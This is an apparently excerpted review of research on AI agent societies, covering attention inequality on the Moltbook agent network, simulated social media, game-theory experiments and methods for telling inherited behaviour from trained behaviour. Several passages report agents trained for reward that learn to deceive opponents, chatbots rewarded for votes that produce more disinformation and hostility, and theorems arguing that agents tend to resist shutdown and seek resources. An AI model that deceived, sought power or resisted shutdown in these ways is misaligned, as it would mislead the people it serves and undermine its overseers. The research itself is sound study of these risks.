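More capable models followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its distance from independent choices was −0.85. The most capable model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the leading models of late 2026 may follow the crowd less than those tested on a task this simple.

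### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities while people watch. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can register an agent by pointing it to the platform's instruction file. The owner usually writes a prompt that sets the agent's interests and style.

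Meta announced in March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments were inactive by early March. But the platform evidently kept growing. *Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, while the October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million.

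Researchers have reported very high Gini coefficients for Moltbook, but the figures measure different things.

Goyal and colleagues compared how many posts and comments each author wrote in five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit. Over the same two weeks, the Gini coefficient of this activity was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the content on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found almost the same coefficient, 0.839, for all of Moltbook in its first three and a half days.

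These figures measure output rather than attention, and differences in running time alone could explain much of the inequality. By default, the software behind many of the agents checks Moltbook every 30 minutes, so an agent that runs for two weeks checks 672 times, while one switched off after four hours checks eight times. The comparison with Reddit may also reflect the platforms' ages, since Moltbook was in its first two weeks and Reddit was long established.

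Upvotes measure attention. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in the first 12 days, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992. The coefficient for posts was only 0.601, so prolific posting can't explain the inequality in upvotes. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837.

Some of these votes were probably not genuine. One post had 886,840 upvotes when only about 15,000 accounts had posted or commented, although Moltbook reported 1.5 million sign-ups. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a Moltbook post about a flaw in the voting system, with working code that sent 50 votes at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover the same days and a further month, but no post in them has more than 7,858 upvotes. Either the platform later removed votes or the two datasets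 missed different posts. Upvotes per agent are still extremely unequal in their data, with a coefficient given as 0.901 in one passage and 0.931 in another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the reputation score on an agent's profile, though they give 0.966 in one passage. Karma barely correlated with how active an agent was (0.05), and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts. They conclude that the top accounts did not earn their karma by taking part. Fake votes could produce the same pattern.

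### Early arrivals, owners and scripts

Moltbook shows some signs of cumulative advantage. Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by when they first posted. Agents in the earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes, with a median of 21, while those in the latest averaged 1.9, with a median of 1. However, the early agents had more days to collect votes and less competition, and they may have had more skilled owners. Price and colleagues therefore don't claim that early popularity caused later popularity.

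Moltbook's feed probably contributed to this concentration, because it ranks posts by score, much like the sorted list in the strong-influence worlds. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes barely correlated with its length (0.063) but correlated moderately with its number of comments (0.317). They suggest that early upvotes move a post up the feed, where it attracts comments and more upvotes. Nobody has run a second Moltbook without visible scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

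Moltbook's instructions also influenced where attention went. Many agents regularly fetched a checklist from the platform and carried it out. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist. More than half of all posts received no upvotes, and with so few votes, a handful of popular posts can account for most of them. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the daily number of posts halved.

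People were behind much of the activity too. Zhang and colleagues found that it peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any time. About 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. In the largest such operation, 136 accounts posted the same message 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. The accounts' owner most likely wanted the profit, so the campaign is poor evidence that language models have learned greed. Other accounts were probably simple scripts. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined typically waited 0.012 seconds between actions.

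Moltbook therefore shows how unequal attention can become on a platform for agents, but not how much of that inequality comes from the models. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) likewise describes the platform as a hybrid of people and AI, because people design the agents and write their prompts.

### Familiar totals, unfamiliar conversations

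Moltbook resembles human networks in its overall statistics. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few agents and posts accounted for a very large share of activity and popularity, as on human sites, and that interest in posts faded in a similar way. Hou and Ji found that Moltbook had about as many connections as a human network of its size.

The agents' conversations are very different from those on human platforms. Reciprocity is the share of connections that go both ways, meaning that both agents have replied to each other. Holtz measured 20% in the first days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Most agents that posted (91.4%) never commented under their own posts.

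Agents rarely quarrelled. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify how comments related to the posts above them, and it labelled only 0.01% of the relations as conflict. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* that negative posts attracted many more replies than others, but most of these replies were neutral. If the agents had simply copied how people behave on social media, they should have argued much more. Their instructions may explain some of the difference, and so may their lack of lasting memory, which makes it hard to keep up a friendship or a feud.

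There is little evidence of factions. Zhang and colleagues report that agents developed "tribal identities", but they searched posts for keywords, which shows what agents wrote about, not how they treated outsiders. The clearest bloc that Price and colleagues found was 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano. One was called XNO_Advocate_Bot, which suggests its owner set it up to promote Nano.

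*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares Moltbook with records of face-to-face contact between people. With suspect accounts removed, the Gini coefficient for how connected each participant was came to 0.78 for the agents and 0.37 for the people. The paper attributes the inequality among agents to the platform's design rather than to their cognitive limits. However, nobody can meet thousands of people in person, so at least part of the gap would probably appear on any large online forum.

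### Followers and factions in a simulated network

A simulation avoids some of these problems, because researchers control the agents, the feed and the votes. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. They based each user on the age, income, religion, party and other traits of a respondent to a survey of American voters, and had a language model add details such as hobbies.

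At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The user saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from other accounts.

Posts that already had many reposts were more likely to be among the five shown from other accounts. This is a simple recommendation algorithm, though it ignores users' politics, so Larooij and Törnberg are only partly right to describe the platform as having no such algorithms.

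The users formed like-minded clusters. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

(E − I) / (E + I)

The E-I index, (E − I)/(E + I), compares the number of follows between political groups (E) with the number within them (I). It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so 92% of follows stayed within a group. Followers were also very unevenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83, and the top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one run it was 0.01.

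The researchers then tried six changes that others had proposed for real platforms, in deliberately extreme versions.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Like-minded clusters | Extra attention for partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | E–I index of −0.84 | Slight |
| Show other accounts' posts in order of time | 56 | No improvement | Increased |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
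| Favour posts from political opponents | 188 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Slightly weaker (−0.74) | Much reduced |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Hide users' biographies when others decide whom to follow | 192 | Little effect | Little effect |

Ordering posts by time reduced the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, although the average number of followers stayed at 6.9. Favouring empathetic posts made attention slightly more unequal by the same measure, because a few high-scoring posts got most of the exposure.

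Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media. Users repost what provokes a reaction, and reposts show the author to new people. Some of them become followers, so the author's next post reaches more users. If this structure is the cause, changing the recommendation algorithm can't fully solve the problems.

They have good evidence on unequal followings. The same model with the same personas produced a much flatter distribution once popular posts stopped getting extra exposure. Neither the training text nor the prompts can explain that change. It also shows that the feed, which they had played down, caused much of the inequality. If users had followed one another at random, the coefficient would have been only about 0.2, so the remaining inequality still needs an explanation. Reposting may account for some of it, and differences in how appealing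 the users were may account for more.

The structural explanation is weaker for the like-minded clusters. Every user had a political persona, and the model had learned from text, including text about social media, how such people talk and whom they tend to follow. It may even have been drawing on published findings about echo chambers. Showing users more posts from political opponents had little effect on the clusters, though it should have loosened them if the feed were the main cause. Hiding biographies also had little effect, perhaps because the posts revealed the users' politics. These results suggest the clusters came mainly from the users' choices about whom to follow.

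Larooij and Törnberg's explanation also relies on those choices, since it assumes that users repost in an emotional and partisan way. The platform can amplify that habit, but users must already have it. Llama and DeepSeek models gave broadly the same results as GPT-4o-mini, but they had also learned from human text and played the same kind of personas. To find out whether the platform alone can create such clusters, researchers would have to run it with users that start with no politics.

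## What training for reward adds

The simulated users in Larooij and Törnberg's network gained followers, but nobody had trained the model behind them to seek followers. Developers can train a model to do so with reinforcement learning. In Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' boat game, agents trained by this method learned to choose partners by colour without any human text. Language models, however, have already been trained on a great deal of human text when reinforcement learning begins. If they then become greedy or partisan, the reward may have created the behaviour or brought out a tendency they learned from the text.

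### Strengthening what scores

In pretraining, the correct next token is the one that an author wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and a reward function scores it. Developers then adjust the parameters θ to make the average score as high as possible. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the objective as

max_θ E_x [ E_{y ∼ p_θ(·|x)} r(x, y) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the model and r is its score. For ordinary conversation, the score usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer.

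Suppose a developer rewards an agent for every coin it keeps. The agent divides 10 coins twice, keeping 5 the first time and 9 the second. The average reward is 7, so training makes keeping 9 more likely and keeping 5 less likely, even if every book in the corpus recommended an equal split.

The agent has to try keeping 9 before it can learn to do so from reward, and what it tries depends on its earlier training. Under the post-training formula introduced with Shapira and colleagues' results, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But a response that the base model gives once in a thousand attempts becomes about 96% likely if it receives 10 more units of reward than the alternative and β is 1. Reward can therefore turn a rare pattern in the text into a model's normal behaviour, in which case the text and the objective both cause that behaviour.

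*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning amplified one pattern and suppressed the others in models pretrained on known mixtures of mathematical text. Social behaviour may leave more room for novelty, because an agent that acts many times can combine familiar steps into a plan that nobody wrote down.

### Why many goals favour resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer play, and a reason to take over other machines. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money, which it could use to buy chess books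 and tutors. The argument does not assume that the robot learned greed from human text.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. A small decision tree shows the idea. An agent has one coin and two possible first moves:

- Spend the coin today, when the shop sells only a lamp.
- Keep the coin until tomorrow, when the shop sells a book and a ticket, and buy one of them.

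The agent keeps its purchase forever, so only the final item matters. Suppose the three items are worth 1, 2 and 3 units of reward, in some order.

| Lamp | Book | Ticket | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Spend |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Spend |

Keeping the coin is best in four of the six cases. If the shop sold n different items tomorrow, keeping it would be best in n/(n + 1) of the cases, or 99% with 99 items.

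This is also what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions". They take any reward function, shuffle which outcomes get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each move. They define power as the reward an agent can expect to get, averaged over many possible goals. If each item's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can only get the lamp expects ½, while one that can choose between the book and the ticket expects ⅔.

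The theorem needs several conditions:

- The long-run outcomes open to the agent after one move must include a copy of those open to it after the other. In the shop, swapping the lamp and the book in the list of rewards turns the smaller set of outcomes into part of the larger one.
- These outcomes must not overlap with any others the agent could reach.
- The agent must care about its average reward over unlimited time, so that a day's delay costs nothing.
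- The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to observe them, and its behaviour must be optimal.

A second result drops the requirement of unlimited patience, but the symmetry it needs is harder to find in practice.

Being switched off leaves an agent with a single outcome, so under these conditions most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their model includes no other agents with goals. The model also doesn't imply endless hoarding, since the agent that keeps its coin buys something with it the next day. If an agent never spends, the best explanation is that it is rewarded for the balance itself.

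### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem gives equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, which isn't how developers choose rewards. If a developer rewards an agent for bringing home a lamp, the agent's best move is to buy the lamp. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage an agent to seek the wrong kind of power.

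Trained agents also need not be optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Training strengthens the actions that earned reward, which may produce a set of habits without any plan to get more reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to agents that learn a goal in training. They assume that training picks the goal at random from the goals that fit the rewards the agent received. This is a useful simplification for an agent trained from scratch, but it is much less plausible for a language model, because pretraining has already made some goals far easier to learn than others.

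*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the argument but argues that it will probably predict behaviour best where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with a wallet and a job in a simulated town rarely has such a chance. However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites some evidence from games, an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's score took the most power-seeking actions.

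### One model, two rewards

To isolate the effect of an objective, researchers have to change the reward and keep the model and the game the same. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game called Trust-and-Split.

In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other can't see. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The players earn the most points in total if they report their hands truthfully and give every coin to whoever values it more, taking turns as the hands change.

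Piche and colleagues trained copies of the same Qwen model with the same learning method. They rewarded some copies for their own points and others for the sum of both players' points.

| Pairing | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own points | 27.5 each |
| Two agents trained on the sum | 49.9 each |
| One of each | 50.6 for the own-points agent, 17.5 for the other |

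The agents trained to maximize their own points told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Each got five coins, worth an average of 5.5 points per coin, or 27.5 points in total. The other agents got nearly the maximum of 50 points.

The reward clearly caused the difference here. Human text probably isn't necessary for defection, since small neural networks rewarded for their own points learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma in the 1990s. The language models tended to cooperate more in that game at first, but rewarding them for their own points removed that tendency in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried.

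When a greedy agent met a generous one, they earned unequal points, with a Gini coefficient of 0.24 (the maximum for two agents is 0.5). Two greedy agents earned the same low amount. A town of agents trained entirely on individual profit could therefore be poor and fairly equal, at least until its trading rules began to concentrate wealth.

Training for reward also taught an agent to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained it against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. The agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and its opponent gave in. Human text certainly contains lies, so the reward may only have selected one of them, but nobody had shown the agent this lie as an example to follow.

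A more elaborate training method, which accounted for how each move affected the partner's score, produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against greedy players. In two of the eight runs, the agents still ended up greedy.

### Training to win an audience

None of those agents belonged to a group. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a reward for winning votes, which could encourage hostility between groups. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news.

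For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different personas, who each gave their thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou trained the model on the message most of them chose and the reasoning that had led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. They compared the trained models with the untrained versions on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

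The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with problems, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populism: 26.7% to 29.9%; disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populism: 23.0% to 25.0%; disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4% |
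| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These changes are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. For elections, the summary combines results from two models, reporting Llama's 4.9% gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes under the method that produced those increases. The increases are also relative, so 12.5% more populism means that populist messages rose from 26.7% to 30.0% of the total.

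The populist messages do show hostility towards an outgroup. Before training, one candidate's statement called him a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the statement opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou had rewarded the model for winning votes, and attacks on opponents increased as a side effect.

Some of this hostility was present before the training for reward, since a quarter of the campaign statements were already populist, and the method works by selecting winners from what the model writes. The simulated voters had also learned from human text, so both the messages and the preference for them came from text. El and Zou's comparison doesn't separate the effect of training to win from the effect of further training of any kind. Adding a model trained on the losing messages would help to separate them. Llama's disinformation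 on social media fell as its posts became more popular, so the same reward can have opposite effects on different models.

Other experiments suggest that the details of the reward matter. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the rate of deception rose by only about 2 points after 50 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured a business, and fell by about as much with one that favoured honesty. Neither change was statistically clear. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that agents learned to steer other players' votes when the reward measured that influence directly.

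### Reasoning models and the common pot

Developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, largely with rewards for correct solutions in subjects like mathematics. Two groups of researchers asked whether such models are also more selfish. Both used a public-goods game, in which a player's payoff is

(e − cᵢ) + α · Σⱼ cⱼ / N

Here e is the player's starting sum, cᵢ is what the player contributes, α is the factor by which the game multiplies the pot and N is the number of players. With four players and a doubled pot, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every player, including the contributor. The group gains if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins.

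Li and Shirado (2025) ran this version 100 times per model in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 runs and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in 2. Extended thinking made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 runs without it and 93 with it.

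Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, which is another way that differences between agents can lead to unequal wealth.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than their reward, so this comparison can't show that reinforcement learning made o1 selfish. Another of Li and Shirado's experiments gives a reason to doubt that it did. When they had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% without further training. In one run, the last step GPT-4o planned for itself was to ensure its self-interest. In textbook game theory, a rational player contributes nothing in a single round of this game, and reasoning may lead models to that answer. If so, the selfishness still came from human text, but from writing about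 game theory rather than accounts of greedy people.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven agents, 15 rounds and 20 tokens per agent in each round. The agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3.

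The results for o3-mini, however, don't fit the paper's title. The model contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its behaviour at the high setting varied widely, but more reasoning evidently doesn't always reduce cooperation, even within one model.

### Later models

The gap between reasoning and ordinary models looks less general in a 2026 study. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%. Across generations, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, while Google's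 Flash models became more cooperative.

Average cooperation rates can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. These reasoning models respond to how their partners treat them, so it is hard to call them simply selfish.

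The set-up of the game affects cooperation at least as much as the choice of model. In Li and Shirado's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. It cooperated only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's experiment, which used repeated rounds, neutral labels for the options and a range of opponents.

Affonso attributes the differences between developers to their training, but a developer's models share data and methods as well as rewards. *Coopshift* instead compares each of seven models with itself at successive stages of training. When agents could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after later training on preferences or rewards. Most of the extra decline therefore appeared before the later stage.

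The later stage had large effects in some models, but in different directions. In a public-goods game where players got back 0.8 of each unit they contributed, DeepSeekMath's cooperation fell from 36% to 4% after reinforcement learning. Zephyr's rose from 57% to 91% after preference training, although it became less generous in a donation game. DeepSeekMath's base version cooperated about 99% of the time whatever the payoffs, so it may have been repeating a favoured option more than choosing to share.

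## Experiments that could tell the sources apart

In 2025, two groups of researchers agreed that language-model agents playing a simple game settled on a shared name, but disagreed about why. Any experiment on factions or wealth concentration among agents faces the same problem.

### A dispute over a naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran populations of 24 copies of one model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its prompt never mentioned a population. With each of the four models they tried, the whole population still settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models.

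Some letters won much more often than others. Agents on two of the models had no measurable preference on their first move, so this bias did not always start with individuals. In a version with only the letters M and Q, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. But they did not treat the two letters alike. After one sequence of two failures, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this grew as the agents kept meeting.

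*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the agents might be repeating what they had read, since the training text includes papers on coordination games that report that players converge. To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the game resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and gave the best move. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also criticised the simulation code for trimming each agent's list of letters to the last one that matched, which makes further matches likely.

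The original researchers replied that this trimming is a standard part of the naming game, and that recall can't explain their results (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*). When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. Sticking to the first letter that works is sensible against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They added that a few agents who always used another letter could overturn a settled convention, and that some Llama 3.1 populations switched letters even without such agents. An agent that was only reproducing the known result that these games converge would not switch in either case. They conceded that it may be impossible to rule out recall in the ultimatum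 game, because most models in their informal tests said they had based their choices on the published literature.

Barrie and Törnberg establish that convergence alone is poor evidence of anything new, since an agent that remembered the literature would also converge, but they don't show that the agents used what they could remember. The best evidence in the reply is which letter won. The agents can't have copied that result from a paper, because the favoured letters differed between models and the claim that M beats Q is in no textbook.

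The bias may still depend on the training text, because a tendency to prefer M after a certain history must come from training. Convergence, however, can occur without a language model. Flint Ashery and colleagues' theoretical model, which uses very simple agents, follows the same course as the language-model populations. The prompt also rewarded agents for matching, as Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Most likely, then, the rules produced the convention, while training and interaction together determined which letter it would be.

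In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words that refer to people. Individual agents on all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet populations on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay". Group size affected the results throughout. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew.

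A bias test on one agent can get even the direction of a population's bias wrong. Results from ten agents may also not hold for a thousand, so an experiment that compares two causes has to keep the population size the same.

### Audits of simulated societies

The naming game is one of the better-controlled experiments in this field. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents must differ from one another, interact directly, keep memories and be unable to tell what the experiment is about. Prompts must not push agents towards the result, and results must be compared with data on real people instead of idealised theories. The audit found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six.

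To measure recognition, the researchers gave six leading models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models, so the problem is probably growing. The models recognised about 95% of bargaining, dictator and ultimatum games but only 25% of open-ended agent societies. A generous split in a dictator game may therefore be a remembered answer, which is much less likely for behaviour in a simulated town.

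Zhou and colleagues also reran five published experiments with the faults removed. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and 56% of them came to believe a false story. Deleting that instruction cut the figure to 33%. A second experiment had reported that agents arrange their friendships so that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. The share of such balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out who liked whom from conversation. In a third, agents followed the majority less when they heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally.

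Zhou and colleagues reran a simulation in which newcomers choose friends, this time hiding how many friends each agent had. A few agents still became very well connected. Unequal attention may therefore not depend on visible popularity counts, at least in a simulation where agents get to know one another by talking.

The audit has weaknesses too. Language models made many of the judgements, and they agreed only moderately with human judges on whether a prompt pushes agents towards a result (an average of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A model that recognises an experiment may also behave as it would have otherwise. Still, in the false-story experiment, a single instruction accounted for about two-fifths of the agents who ended up believing the story.

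Chen cites a related argument from *Behavior Is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) that a claim of emergent behaviour needs an ablation, which means removing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect goes away. For social norms, Anagnou and Salge propose two tests of this kind. One is to remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and see whether the norm disappears. The other is to run the same population many times and see whether it always ends up with the same norm.

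The second test is especially useful for factions. If a town splits along the same line in every run, something the runs share caused the split, such as the model, the prompts or the map. If the line changes from run to run, chance events early in each run decided it. Telling these cases apart takes many runs, and most published simulations report only one, according to *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026). The paper's experiment ran a world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point. Many of the same pairs formed ties across runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain.

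The same experiment transplanted one agent's memory or persona into another. Either transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. These figures add up to more than 100%, so memory and persona must carry some of the same information, and the behaviour can't be divided into separate shares for each.

### Starting the same town in different places

Repeated runs are more informative if they start differently. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, had groups of agents discuss a question after giving them different average opinions at the start. If the agents simply influence one another, the group should end near its starting average. If the model has a strong view of its own, the group should end near that view wherever it starts. Yang writes the final average as

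m* = (1 − κ) · m₀ + κ · p

where m₀ is the starting average, p is the model's own view and κ, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly that view pulls.

All four models that Yang compared ended close to where they started on debatable questions such as remote work, but they differed on settled facts. When asked how much of the Earth is covered by water, groups of Qwen agents ended at about 71% whether they began at 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting points. Some of the agreement among agents came from mutual influence and some from the model's prior knowledge, which an earlier experiment had treated as one phenomenon.

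Researchers could use the same method on favouritism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in one town start with a scripted history in which they favour their own group by 2 points, and agents in another by 8. After a month, favouritism is 4.0 points in the first town and 5.2 in the second. The gap has shrunk from 6 points to 1.2, so κ is 0.8, and solving for p gives 4.5. Conformity to the early examples explains the remaining gap. Something else pulls both towns towards 4.5, possibly the training text, the objective or the rules.

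Yang also looked for polarisation. Two communities that started with opposite opinions moved towards each other by default with all five models tested, and stayed apart only when the prompt told agents to discount opposing views. The agents exchanged opinions briefly and had nothing to win or lose, so this is weak evidence about rival groups competing for money. Still, a researcher who finds hostile camps should first check whether the prompt caused them.

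### Changing the text

The most direct test of inheritance is to pretrain several models on versions of a corpus with different amounts of partisan text, keeping the architecture, training method, post-training, prompts and town rules the same. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. Favouritism should fall as partisan text is removed if the models inherit it from that text, but should not change if it comes from the reward or the rules.

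An experiment that removes partisan documents from a training corpus needs a control, because those documents also teach vocabulary, history and how to follow an argument. Without them, a model might treat groups equally because it has learned little about what a group is. Researchers should therefore remove an equal amount of unrelated text from a comparison corpus and check that both models can still describe group rivalry accurately. Post-training can also reintroduce the removed material, especially if another language model writes the examples.

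Two separate edits to the training text could show whether an agent has copied what people do or the ideals they profess. The first would change what people do but keep what the writers praise. For example, traders in a story would share with outsiders while the narrator still calls loyalty the highest virtue. The second would keep the conduct and change the praise. An agent that learned from conduct should respond mainly to the first edit, and an agent that learned from professed ideals should respond mainly to the second.

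Old books are an easier source of different text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from digitised library books. Text from that period can't describe minimal-group experiments, the prisoner's dilemma or the ultimatum game, because nobody had invented them. If such a model favoured a group called Blue over a group called Gold, it would not be repeating accounts of those experiments.

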